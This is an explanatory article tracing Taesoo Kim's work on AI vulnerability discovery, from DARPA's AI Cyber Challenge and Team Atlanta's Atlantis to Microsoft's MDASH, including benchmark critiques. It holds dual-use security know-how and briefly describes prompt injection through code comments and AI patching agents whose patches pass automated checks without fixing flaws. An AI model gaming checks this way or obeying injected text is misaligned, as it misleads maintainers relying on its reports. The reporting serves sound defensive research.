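# Taesoo Kim on AI that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities

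## 2023 to 2024: why Kim distrusted language models, and what changed his mind

Taesoo Kim is a computer scientist who studies how to find and remove security flaws in large software systems such as operating systems and compilers. He received his doctorate from MIT in 2014, joined Georgia Tech the same year and became a full professor there in 2022. While a professor, he was also a vice president at Samsung Research, where he led the development of an operating system for a security chip, according to *Taesoo Kim*, a Black Hat conference biography. He is now on leave from the university and is a vice president for security research at Microsoft. His opinion of AI carries weight because he had spent his career on conventional tools for finding flaws before he led Team Atlanta, which won the largest contest yet held in finding them with AI.

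### Finding a flaw and proving it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner does not want. In a typical case, a program reads a message that states its own length and, without checking that number, copies that many bytes into a space that is too small. Whoever wrote the message can then overwrite adjacent memory.

Before language models, Kim's field had two main automatic methods for catching such mistakes in a running program. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see which ones crash it. A good fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and varies those further. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a chosen point in the code. Every branch on the way adds a condition (the first byte must be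 7, the length must exceed 100), and a solver looks for one input that meets them all.

Both methods work badly on very large programs. The Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code and more than 400 system calls, which other programs use to request its services. Random variation rarely produces the right calls in the right order with the right arguments. Symbolic execution has to build up its conditions one instruction at a time, and it fails outright on some code. In *From Skeptics to Believers* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Kim gives the example of the web server NGINX. He expected it to compare two pieces of text directly, but it uses a hash function to turn the text into a number and compares numbers. Reversing a hash function is impractical, so the solver cannot work out which text would pass the check.

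Another method, static analysis, examines code without running it. It covers more code than fuzzing but tends to produce false positives, which are reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. Kim complains that developers who receive many of these stop using the tool. A fuzzer's report includes the input that caused the crash, so developers have little reason to dispute it.

Kim considers producing that input the hard part. Writing for Team Atlanta in August 2024, he gave the example of CVE-2021-43267 (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). This bug in a Linux networking protocol is a length mistake of the kind described above. A researcher found it by searching the source code for suspicious memory allocations, but to trigger it, an attacker must first set up the protocol properly and then put a carefully chosen false length in the right field.

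### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest that it ran with the health research agency ARPA-H. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA wanted to learn what large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could add, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, and several of Kim's team-mates had competed in it. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of AIxCC that Kim co-authored, notes that the earlier contest used compiled programs on a purpose-built operating system, while AIxCC used real open-source software in C and Java.

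DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) sets out the semifinal rules, which shaped much of what followed. The organisers planted flaws in copies of well-known projects. Each system received the source code, a history of recent changes and a harness, which is a small program that feeds data to one part of the software. To score for a discovery, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw when the program runs and so shows that the flaw is real and reachable. It also had to identify the change that introduced the flaw and the automatic checker that would catch it. It could submit a patch only after doing all this. The patch had to remove the flaw and keep the program working, and DARPA kept some of the tests secret. Wrong submissions reduced a team's total.

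DARPA offered a total of $29.5 million in prizes. Seven teams would each win $2 million in the semifinal. *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025), a post by rival finalist Trail of Bits, lists prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three teams in the final. Kim's team won $2 million in 2024 and the $4 million first prize a year later.

### A first trial, and a semifinal

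Team Atlanta had more than 30 members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, and elsewhere. Some had won major hacking competitions. "As hackers we started this competition as AI skeptics," Kim told Georgia Tech (2025) after the August 2025 final. In 2023, he said on an OpenSSF podcast, the team tried every available language model service on its own benchmark and judged them "not usable at all". The team decided not to use AI and to show what traditional techniques could do. Kim says "two years ago" in the podcast's rather garbled transcript, which means 2023 because he recorded it soon after the final, although it came out in February 2026.

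The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 systems on five projects: the Linux kernel, NGINX, the database engine SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. Together the systems found 22 different planted flaws and patched 15. DARPA's later account of the final said the semifinal systems had found 37% of the planted flaws.

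Team Atlanta qualified, earning five badges for being first to find a flaw and one for a patch, but its performance was uneven. The team had put most of its engineering effort into the Linux kernel. Kim had the impression that no team's system had worked properly there, although DARPA reported discoveries in every project. Team Atlanta's Java tools did poorly on Tika. One patch stopped the crash and passed the public tests but failed the secret ones.

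The result that drew the most attention was that Atlantis, the team's system, found a flaw in SQLite that DARPA had not put there. Users of SQLite's text-search module set certain options in pairs, a name followed by a value. The code did not check that the value was present, so a name on its own made the program read one position past the end of the list, find an empty pointer and crash. One line of SQL could cause the crash. According to Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, Atlantis also produced a patch in about 15 minutes, including building and checking.

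The find earned no points. The team says previously unknown bugs did not count, but under DARPA's guide they were supposed to earn the same points as planted ones. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the guide limited the search to changes made on top of the original code, and this flaw was in the original. Georgia Tech's *Cybersecurity Team Wins $2 Million in Grand Challenge Semi-Final* adds to the confusion by describing a bug in the competition itself, which the team had noticed from the scoreboard. DARPA's version, in which SQLite was one of the test projects, fits the technical details much better.

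The flaw was also small. Atlantis had demonstrated a crash but not an exploit (an input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine), and the team conceded that human researchers might call the flaw trivial. Even so, Project Zero (2024), Google's vulnerability research team, credited the find with inspiring it to try its own AI agent on SQLite, where the agent found a memory flaw that an attacker could exploit.

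### The renamed-code test

"Immediately after semifinal, everything changed," Kim told OpenSSF. A simple test persuaded him. The names of variables and functions reveal a lot about what code does, and anyone can guess the purpose of a function called "check_password_length" without reading it. The team replaced such names with meaningless words, and also wrote new programs that no model could have seen in training. Early models could not follow the code at all once the names were gone. Around the time of the semifinal, newer models could still follow it no matter how the team tried to fool them.

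The design is sensible because removing the names stops a model from guessing by label, and using new code stops it from repeating training data about a well-known program and its bugs. The model has to rely on how the code behaves, meaning which value goes where and under what condition.

The result offered Kim a way past the NGINX problem. If a model recognises a hash function from its structure, the symbolic executor can treat that function as if it returned the text unchanged. The solver then only has to find text equal to the expected text. Equal texts have equal hashes, so the answer also works on the real program.

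The SQLite post offers some support for his timing. Its author gave the crash log, the triggering inputs and the faulty function to two models of that summer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and simply asked for a fix. Both came close. Claude's patch prevented the crash but didn't correct the read past the end of the list. GPT-4o's patch checked for the end of the list but, in the author's reading, protected only one of the two affected options.

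The renaming test is weak evidence of understanding, though. Kim named no models and gave no scores, so readers can't tell whether the newer ones were nearly always right or just right more often than before. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) shows what a full version involves. It gave seven models ten attempts at each of over 1,000 bugs and over 1,000 altered copies, and counted a success only when a patch passed every test. Being able to follow a function also doesn't mean a model can find the flaw in it, let alone construct an input that reaches the flaw.

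Published results are also less encouraging than Kim's. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models got worse at detecting vulnerabilities after researchers renamed variables, reordered code or changed its formatting. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that disguising the code often lowered detection but sometimes raised it, because the original surface cues had been misleading. A steady score after renaming could therefore hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that when models reached the right verdict on a piece of code, their reasoning was often faulty, which a test that marks only the answer would miss.

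Meaningless names are a fairly mild form of interference. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which wrong but plausible names did more harm than random strings, at least to small code models. Its own case study used Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model than any Kim could have tried in 2024, and found that wrong names survived when the model reconstructed disguised code. In Microsoft's 2026 interview *From research to reality*, Kim recommended research into whether software makers could choose symbol names that confuse an attacker's AI.

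The test showed that a defect that had ruled out language models was gone, which gave a security team good reason to try them again. It could not show how far to trust them. Even so, by the time of the podcast, Kim said, every security research project in his part of Georgia Tech relied on language models.

### What Kim wrote in 2024

Kim's writing from the time does not quite fit the story of a sceptic won over by evidence. The page *Taesoo Kim* on Team Atlanta's site lists him as the author of the post that introduced the team the week after the semifinal. There he recalled that the team had expected from the outset to use language models "aggressively", because it assumed DARPA would design the contest to favour them. It built static analysis around model prompts and began tuning models on past bugs and their fixes. Within four or five months it had a cyber reasoning system based on language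 models, named Skynet, that "performed surprisingly well on our benchmark". Kim did not call the models unusable, though he mentioned limits, such as a model that could take in only 16,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, while the kernel ran to 20 million lines.

In this version, the team turned to fuzzing because of the competition's rules. After the kick-off in March 2024, the team learned that a proof of vulnerability meant a crashing input. Kim wrote that this requirement "significantly discourages the adoption of LLMs in finding bugs", since a fuzzer that finds a bug almost always has the triggering input already. DARPA then settled on standard harness formats, so the team no longer needed a model to work out how to run each project. DARPA also dropped a plan to make systems classify each bug and instead asked for the change that introduced it, which a mechanical search through the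 project's history can find. Its guide barred custom-trained models from the semifinal, so the team couldn't use its tuning work there. Zhang and colleagues later described the requirement to prove a vulnerability before patching it as a design flaw, because it penalised systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery.

Kim's two accounts largely agree that the semifinal system did not depend on language models. He ended the 2024 post by writing that, with a baseline system running, it was time to explore putting language models into the workflow, which would be an odd remark if the system already depended on them. The accounts differ on the cause, which Kim gave as contest rules in 2024 and bad models in 2025. Both explanations could be true. Off-the-shelf services may have failed the team's trial while its own pipeline, with program analysis around the models, did better. But the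 2024 post is the more reliable source on what the team did in those months, because Kim wrote it within days of the semifinal.

Kim's colleagues gave language models more credit than he did. The SQLite post, by the doctoral student Hanqing Zhao, presents Atlantis as based on language models from end to end, and in November 2024 Zhao told Georgia Tech that the approach was to "mimic the expertise of seasoned security researchers using LLMs". The post supports this description for the patch, which several language model agents wrote and revised against automatic checks. It does not identify the component that produced the crashing input, which could have been a conventional fuzzer. Kim's recollection that the team used traditional tools in the semifinal may therefore be right about finding bugs, but it leaves out the patching.

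## 2025: how Atlantis won, and what Kim concluded from it

After the semifinal, Team Atlanta built language models into almost every part of Atlantis and kept improving its fuzzers and symbolic executors. In the final, the seven remaining systems ran for about six days with no human help. The final's scored round began on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the winner at DEF CON in August.

### What the final asked for

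Each team received 48 scored tasks drawn from 24 open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws, according to Zhang and colleagues. Teams had 12 hours for each task that covered a whole project and six hours for each that covered a single code change. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points and a patch up to six. Systems could also earn up to one point for each warning from a static analysis tool by judging whether it was real. Correctly linking a proof with its patch or warning in a "bundle" earned up to seven points, and a wrong link could lose a team seven. The organisers then multiplied the score for each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, while one that was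 right 40% of the time lost 13%.

The organisers also dropped the semifinal rule that a team had to prove a flaw before patching it. They tested every patch against all the teams' proofs instead.

### How work moves through Atlantis

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes a system that starts a separate manager program for each task. The manager compiles the software, sets a budget and launches two bug-finding systems. One is Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java, depending on the software's language, and the other is Atlantis-Multilang, which handles both languages. When either produces an input that crashes the program, the manager runs the input again in a copy of the organisers' environment. If the task concerns a code change, the manager also checks that the input does not crash the old version. It discards duplicates by comparing which functions were active when the program crashed. The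 remaining inputs go to the organisers and the patching system. When a patch comes back, the manager bundles it with the input that proves the bug.

Fuzzers do most of the searching, and the language models mainly help them generate better inputs. One module builds a dictionary for each function, a list of words to insert into inputs. For a function that reads web headers, the module asks a model several times which words the code checks for and keeps only those that appear in every answer, such as "Host" and "User-Agent".

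Another module works out the input format. For example, a file might contain a four-byte number followed by a table of that length. Random changes to the table would usually make the number wrong, and the program would reject the file before reaching any code worth testing. The model writes down the rule, and the fuzzer produces files that obey it.

Models also help the fuzzers choose and vary inputs. If a fuzzer in Atlantis-C finds nothing new for two minutes, a model receives a recent input, the functions that input reached and the values of their variables, and proposes changes that might get further. In Atlantis-Multilang, an agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools) marks suspected flaws and the lines of code that lead to them. Half the time, the fuzzer favours starting inputs that already reach those lines. A quarter of the time, it picks at random in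 case the agent is wrong. Bad advice wastes time but can't by itself create a false report, because a report still requires the program to crash.

### Getting past a hash

Kim's main example of what models add to symbolic execution is the NGINX problem, in which a program compares hashes instead of text. A flaw that DARPA planted in Jenkins for the semifinal has the same obstacle and is easier to follow. The program reads the "x-evil-backdoor" header from a web request and continues towards the dangerous code only if the SHA-256 hash of the header's value equals the SHA-256 hash of "breakin the law".

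A symbolic executor treats the header's value as an unknown text x. If the program compared x with "breakin the law" directly, the solver could read off the answer one character at a time. SHA-256 removes that possibility. It puts the text through 64 rounds of additions, shifts and other bit operations, and each round works on the result of the one before, so that every bit of the output ends up depending on every bit of the text. The executor has to write all this as one enormous formula and ask the solver for an x that satisfies

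SHA-256(x) = d,

where d is the known hash. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody could solve this equation in practice. Kim told OpenSSF that reversing a hash is impossible "by definition", which is too strong for the simpler hashes that many programs use for quick lookups. A solver can sometimes find a match for those, but the formulas are still long and slow to solve.

A language model does not need to solve the equation. It only has to recognise that the function is a hash, which the renamed-code test had suggested newer models could do even without helpful names. The system then replaces the hash, for the solver's purposes only, with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The condition becomes

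x = "breakin the law",

and the solver answers at once.

That answer comes from an altered program, so the system must try it on the real one. It works here because identical texts have identical hashes. It would fail if the program stored the hash d instead of the original phrase. The simplified condition would then be x = d, so the solver would return d itself as the header, and the real program would hash it again and reject it. The replacement can also lead the solver to a wrong answer if the program uses the hash for something else, such as choosing a slot in a table. Passing the comparison does not prove the flaw, either. In Jenkins, the request also had to make the program run a command that the automatic checker would recognise as an attack.

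The idea is good, but it contributed little to Team Atlanta's win. Before the final, the team had a model write simplified versions of library functions that its symbolic executor could not analyse, such as the one that receives network data. These were often wrong, and people had to correct them. The team had 13 versions in the end and decided not to generate more during the final. The component that used them produced two of the 118 proofs from Atlantis that passed the organisers' automatic checks.

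### Patching, and staying alive

Zhang and colleagues count eight patching agents in Atlantis, while Kim, in his post for Team Atlanta, gives six. Some worked through fixed steps, others explored the code freely, and two were existing open-source coding agents. An agent looked for the cause of the crash, changed the code, rebuilt the program, reran the proof to check that the crash was gone, and then ran the project's tests. If a step failed, the agent tried again with the error message. Atlantis stopped as soon as any agent succeeded, then checked the patch against further proofs before submitting it.

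A patch can pass these checks without fixing the flaw. Kim's example is a Java patch that catches every possible error, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place. To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler patching agents on the final's flaws and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. The more accurate finalists did better, but 16% of Atlantis's patches were wrong.

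Kim wrote that when his team heard it had won, "relief overshadowed excitement", because one bug could have stopped the whole system. Hours before the deadline, the team had noticed a problem that might have kept Atlantis from patching anything. Atlantis had a rule against patching the test harnesses, which it identified by the word "fuzz" in the file path, and the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names. No project in the final turned out to have such a name.

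The team protected itself mainly by building bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible. Atlantis-C modified the target program heavily to make fuzzing faster, which was risky, while Atlantis-Multilang left it mostly unchanged. If the fastest fuzzer in Atlantis-C failed more than ten times within 20 minutes, the system switched to a more stable one, and if necessary to the slow standard fuzzer that the organisers had used to test the tasks. Some modules used no language model, so they could keep running if a model provider went down or the money ran out.

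The worry proved justified in the final, where Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third, almost stopped scoring partway through. Zhang and colleagues think the likely trigger was a task based on Wireshark, a network analysis program, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's main scheduling machine ran out of memory. Atlantis kept scoring to the end, although it silently failed on every task involving Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents.

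### The results

ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* gives the official counts of flaws and patches for all seven teams. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, gives the teams' total spending in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The figures for Team Atlanta come from Kim and his colleagues.

| | All seven teams | Team Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
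| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 | 43 |
| Patches | 43 planted flaws patched | 41 of 47 patches passed automatic checks |
| Previously unknown flaws found | 18 | 6 |
| Spending on computing and models | about $359,000 | about $103,000 |

DARPA first announced that the teams had found 77% of the planted flaws, based on a total of 70. The organisers later corrected the total to 63, which raises the share to 86%. Team Atlanta's figure of 43 also dates from before the correction. The six previously unknown flaws the team found, three in C and three in Java, appear to include the SQLite flaw from the semifinal. Zhang and colleagues later raised the count of previously unknown flaws for all teams to 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

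Team Atlanta scored 392.76 points, against 219.35 for Trail of Bits and 210.68 for Theori. Patches and bundles made up more than three quarters of Team Atlanta's score, and it did not win by finding many more flaws. The sixth-placed team found 41, only two fewer, but a bug in its submission code lost it most of its patches and it finished with 105 points.

Carney defined the much-quoted cost of $152 per task as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement or a bundle. Dividing the total spending by $152 gives more than 2,300 successes, so many of them must be repeats. Together, the teams spent about $6,600 for each different planted flaw found, although they often paid to find the same ones. Team Atlanta alone spent about $2,400 per flaw. These figures exclude the cost of two years of development.

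### What Kim took from it

Kim's firmest conclusion was that finding a flaw and proving it are "completely different" tasks. He told OpenSSF that anyone can easily point at suspicious code, and that his team had spent far more of its time constructing inputs that reach it. He later gave proving its own stage in MDASH. The final offers some support for this distinction, because Theori produced three correct patches for flaws it had not proved, so its system could evidently locate and understand them. But only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, against 91% of Team Atlanta's. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's errors to bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks, so that comparison exaggerates the value of proof. The organisers scored only finished work, so nobody knows how often the flaws the systems flagged without proof were real.

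He also concluded that models work best with traditional tools. "Giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go," he said in The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025). His team's results favor traditional tools even more strongly than he did. The ordinary fuzzer and the starting inputs supplied with each task accounted for 57% of Atlantis's verified proofs. The two modules in Atlantis-Multilang that relied most on models for new inputs accounted for 13%. The dictionary module, which Kim had offered OpenSSF as an example of how models help, accounted for none. Kim and colleagues point out that these figures undercount the models' contribution, because the fuzzer often started from inputs that other modules had produced.

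A separate experiment gives a better idea of what the models added. Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on the final's tasks under laboratory conditions, and it found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, often where an input had to follow a complicated format or survive several transformations. The researchers, Kim among them, also estimate that a system with only basic fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably, which supports Kim's emphasis on engineering.

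Kim also complained that the models are expensive and can take seconds or minutes to answer, which delays everything that depends on them. Atlantis partly avoids these delays by having a model write a short program that generates inputs, so one slow answer yields many inputs. Kim wrote that the small GPT-4o-mini often beat larger models at his team's tasks, so bigger models weren't always worth the extra money.

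Kim was also uneasy that a language model receives instructions and data together as plain text, so a comment in the code it was examining could act as an instruction. He compared this to cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website treat a visitor's text as part of its own code. He thought models were safe enough to use if developers contained them well.

### Getting Atlantis out of the cloud

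The rules required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a version for an ordinary laptop straight away, but Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Kim admitted that his own lab could not afford to run it that way. The team gave $2 million, half its prize, to the lab to continue the research and run Atlantis on open-source projects.

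The lab's answer was OSS-CRS, a framework for running cyber reasoning systems on one machine and letting them exchange inputs, proofs and patches. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved the three bug-finding parts of Atlantis into the framework. They dropped the symbolic execution components, which were hard to keep working across different projects and had contributed little in the final. They gave Atlantis half the cores of a 32-core machine, 24 hours and $50 of model use per project. It found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. By August, when Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented the work at a conference, the count had fallen to seven bugs in six projects, one of them serious. In March, maintainers had not yet responded to six of the original ten, which may account for the change. Even by the lower count, Atlantis found real bugs on a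 budget that a small project could afford.

Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that OpenSSF had taken on OSS-CRS as an early-stage project in April 2026. By August the framework included components from every finalist. Kim had told reporters at DEF CON that combining the teams' systems would produce a "ridiculously high performing" one. Chin and colleagues showed in their March paper that systems could pass work to one another, but left measuring any improvement to future work.

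Kim also said that Samsung began running Atlantis on its own software immediately after the contest, and that four of his doctoral students formed a company to check smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. He said a human audit typically cost $20,000 to $50,000 and took two weeks or more, and that similar AI techniques could cut the time to between a few hours and a day. He gave no results from Samsung or the company.

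### The forecasts

Around the same time, Kim and Carney gave a joint interview. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can AI Solve the Vulnerability Problem in Critical Infrastructure?* summarises their view that commercial AI tools for finding vulnerabilities could be close and that "self-healing infrastructure" might soon follow, but it does not separate the two men's opinions.

The forecast about commercial tools has held up well. By 2026 large companies were building such systems themselves, including Microsoft, where Kim's team developed MDASH. Zhang and colleagues also point to the striking results that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved early that year in finding and repairing bugs.

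Self-healing infrastructure, meaning systems that repair their own flaws without waiting for people, had not arrived by December 2026 because AI-generated patches still needed human review. Georgia Tech (2026) wrote in September that experts had to verify them, citing the 38% to 46% error rates, though those rates are for the two simpler agents, not the finalists. Kim's group read every patch from OSS-CRS before sending it to a project's maintainers.

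In about September 2025, Kim predicted that hacking contests between AI agents, with no people involved, would arrive "in two years or shortly", which means by about the autumn of 2027. He had some reason for confidence, since one team's agents had already solved a challenge faster than the human competitors at a live contest that year. But in 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still suggesting that future AIxCC-style competitions try having systems attack each other's patches.

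## 2026: MDASH and the claim that the system matters more than the model

After the final, Kim and several teammates discussed which company to join and moved to Microsoft together. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that they saw the best opportunities there because of the code they could reach. Microsoft writes Windows and owns GitHub, one of the world's largest collections of source code. Kim was also struck by how quickly a large company could act once its staff believed in an idea. He said the group went from designing a project to having a production-ready system in six months.

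That system was MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team, which includes several members of Team Atlanta, built it and worked with two groups of Windows attack researchers to find flaws. Kim also leads the company's new FORGE Labs (Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation), which aims to fully automate vulnerability research.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, the May 2026 post that introduced MDASH, traces MDASH's design to the AI Cyber Challenge, especially its lesson about how much engineering a language model needs around it to do professional security work. The post summarizes the lesson this way: "The model is one input. The system is the product."

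Windows is a hard test of that idea. Its source code is private, so models have not learned it in training. An engineer also has to deal with each report, so false positives waste time.

### The five stages

In the prepare stage, MDASH indexes the source code and identifies where an attacker could get data into the program, partly by analyzing past changes. Kim still prefers conventional program analysis for basic facts such as which function calls which. A language model would have to process every line to extract the same facts, at far greater cost.

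In the scan stage, "auditor" agents examine suspicious code and write up possible flaws with their evidence. MDASH has more than 100 specialised agents. Kim gives each one a narrow job because he has seen that an agent told simply to find bugs spends much of its time deciding what a bug is. It does much better when given a past vulnerability and asked to find another like it.

Kim says that putting all the narrow instructions into one prompt doesn't work either, because of what he calls "cognitive load". The model keeps weighing one kind of bug against the others and may find nothing. The team therefore keeps the agents separate and merges their reports afterwards. When the team learns of a kind of flaw that the existing agents miss, it uses past vulnerabilities and their patches to create a new agent for that flaw.

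In the validate stage, agents debate each finding. Kim based the debate on his experience of reporting bugs, to which developers often reply that the program is doing what the documentation describes, even if it crashes. One agent plays a defensive developer, and another plays an exploit writer who argues that the flaw is worth fixing. Kim first described the goal as consensus, then agreed with the interviewer that the majority decides when the agents disagree. A disputed finding can survive, but MDASH marks it as less certain and the later stages spend more effort checking it.

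In MDASH, Microsoft uses a leading model for the most demanding reasoning, cheaper models for much of the debating and a second leading model as an independent check. If a debater cannot refute an auditor's finding, MDASH treats the finding as more credible. That is reasonable as long as the models make different mistakes, since a debate will not catch an error they all share.

The dedupe stage merges reports of the same flaw, for example by grouping those that a single patch would fix.

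Finally, in the prove stage, MDASH tries to build a proof of vulnerability, such as a PDF file that crashes a PDF viewer. It does this only where the type of flaw allows, so some findings rest on the agents' arguments alone. Kim named two types of flaw that agents still handle badly: side channels, where a program leaks secrets through something like its timing, and logical errors from implementing a formal specification incorrectly.

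Specialists can add plugins that supply knowledge the models lack. Microsoft wrote one for the Common Log File System, a Windows component that reads log files in a complicated format. The plugin can build a log file that passes the component's checks and reaches the suspected flaw.

### One flaw, six files

CVE-2026-33824 was a flaw in the Windows service that negotiates encryption keys for IPsec, which secures network traffic. It could have let an attacker run code with very high privileges, without logging in, on machines that accepted IPsec connections, including some VPN servers. Microsoft patched it in April 2026.

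The service kept a record of each message it was handling. Each record included a pointer, the address of a separate piece of memory that held some of the message's data. At one point the service copied a record byte for byte. This duplicated the address but not the memory at that address, so two records pointed to the same memory and the code treated each as its owner. The service freed the memory for reuse when it finished with one record, then freed it again when it finished with the other. This kind of mistake is called a double free, and attackers have well-known ways to use it to take control of a program.

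The evidence was spread over six files. One contained the faulty copy, another filled the shared memory with data from the network, and two others each freed that memory in one place. Copying a record and freeing memory after use are both normal, so a reader who saw only one file would have had little reason to suspect a bug. The main clue was correct code elsewhere in the service, which made a similar copy and then took the step that the faulty code left out. Microsoft designed its auditor agents to look for such inconsistencies.

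The post discusses why "single-model systems missed this bug", but it doesn't name any such system or report testing one. An agent that read one file at a time would almost certainly miss the flaw. A single model that could open any file might find it by the same steps, but only a test could show how often.

### The May results

Microsoft published five main results with the announcement.

| Test | Result |
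|---|---|
| Windows networking and authentication code | 16 CVEs, four of them critical |
| Private sample driver with 21 planted flaws | All 21 found, no false positives |
| Past flaws in the Common Log File System driver | 96% recall on 28 cases |
| Past flaws in the main TCP/IP driver | 100% recall on 7 cases |
| CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities | 88.45% |

The 16 CVEs are the most persuasive evidence, because nobody had told MDASH that those flaws existed. Ten were in the TCP/IP driver, which handles almost all of a Windows computer's internet traffic. In its post, Microsoft presented all 16 as part of its 12 May security update, but also said that it had patched two of them, including CVE-2026-33824, in April. It described MDASH as helping its researchers find the flaws, so the list does not show what the system would have found alone.

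The planted flaws were in a driver that Microsoft uses to interview security researchers. Microsoft had never published the code, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But this was a single run on a teaching example, so it is weak evidence of how many false positives MDASH produces on millions of lines of real Windows code.

For the recall tests, the team ran MDASH on old versions of two drivers and checked whether it found flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years. The samples are small. A system that finds only 65% of such flaws would still find all seven in the TCP/IP driver about one time in 20. The test cases may also overlap with the past CVEs and patches that the team studied to build its specialised agents, since Microsoft does not say whether it kept them out of that work. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find,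 and it attributes the 96% partly to the log-file plugin.

CyberGym, by contrast, is large, public and drawn from 188 open-source projects, but it doesn't test discovery in the usual sense. Someone searching Windows for unknown flaws has no description of them. In CyberGym's default setting, which Microsoft used, the system receives the vulnerable source code and a general description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The description matters a great deal. Of the tasks where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, 82% had vague descriptions that named no function or file.

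MDASH had the highest published score at the time, about five points above the next system's 83.1%. Microsoft had used only generally available models, so it took this as a sign that the surrounding system contributed substantially. The gap is weak evidence for that, since the two leaderboard entries may differ in both their models and the systems around them.

### Holding the models still

By 2 June, when Microsoft opened a wider preview of MDASH, its CyberGym score had risen to 96.55%, according to Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times*. This was a better test of the claim because the models had not changed. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* explains that the team rebuilt the pipeline but kept the same configuration of models as in May. The improvements were mostly in the first two stages. MDASH got better at separating the code under examination from its surroundings, finding where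 untrusted data enters, and tracing which functions call each other. It also began skipping agents that were clearly irrelevant to a project.

MDASH went from solving about 1,333 tasks to about 1,455, so it removed about 70% of its failures without a better model. This is the best evidence for the claim that the system matters more than the model, but it has two weaknesses.

First, the two figures may have been scored differently. The later one counts "any crash", including crashes caused by a flaw other than the one in the task. The May post gives only a "success rate" and does not say what counted as a success. If only the intended flaws counted, some of the improvement came from more lenient scoring.

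The other weakness is that Microsoft used CyberGym results to guide the rebuilding. Some of the changes should help on any code, but others suit this benchmark particularly well. For example, MDASH became better at recognising fuzzing harnesses as entry points, and CyberGym's tasks come from projects that have such harnesses. A fairer test would use flaws that the team had not studied.

Microsoft then ran MDASH with newer models on the 52 tasks it still failed. MDASH solved 19 of them with several GPT-5 models doing the early stages and Claude Opus 4.6 building the proofs. When Microsoft kept the findings from the early stages but used GPT-5.5 for the proofs, the total rose to 21. A cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 raised it to 23, or 44% of the 52.

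The gain came mainly from clearer findings in the scan stage. In one task, the older models had produced a vague warning that cleanup code might free some memory, and the validate stage rejected the report because it could not confirm a path to the flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the line and the function that freed the memory, which gave the debaters something to check. In another task, only the cybersecurity model produced a working proof. It added code to expose a key value inside the program and searched for inputs that pushed the value above 128, instead of analyzing an audio format in enough detail to write a malicious file.

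These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Language models vary from run to run, so the old models might also have solved a few of the 52 on a second attempt. Microsoft does not report giving them one. Its projected scores of 97.8% to 98.1% also assume that the newer models would solve every task MDASH had already solved, but Microsoft did not rerun them on those tasks.

The failures also relate to Kim's older distinction between finding a flaw and proving it. Of the 52 failed tasks, MDASH did not identify the intended flaw in eight, wrongly rejected it in ten and could not build a working proof in 34. Many of those 34 needed inputs in complicated formats, such as fonts or video files. To address this, Microsoft plans to connect MDASH to existing fuzzing services and their collections of sample inputs, much as Atlantis relied on fuzzers. It did not do so for the benchmark run because those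 collections might already contain the answers.

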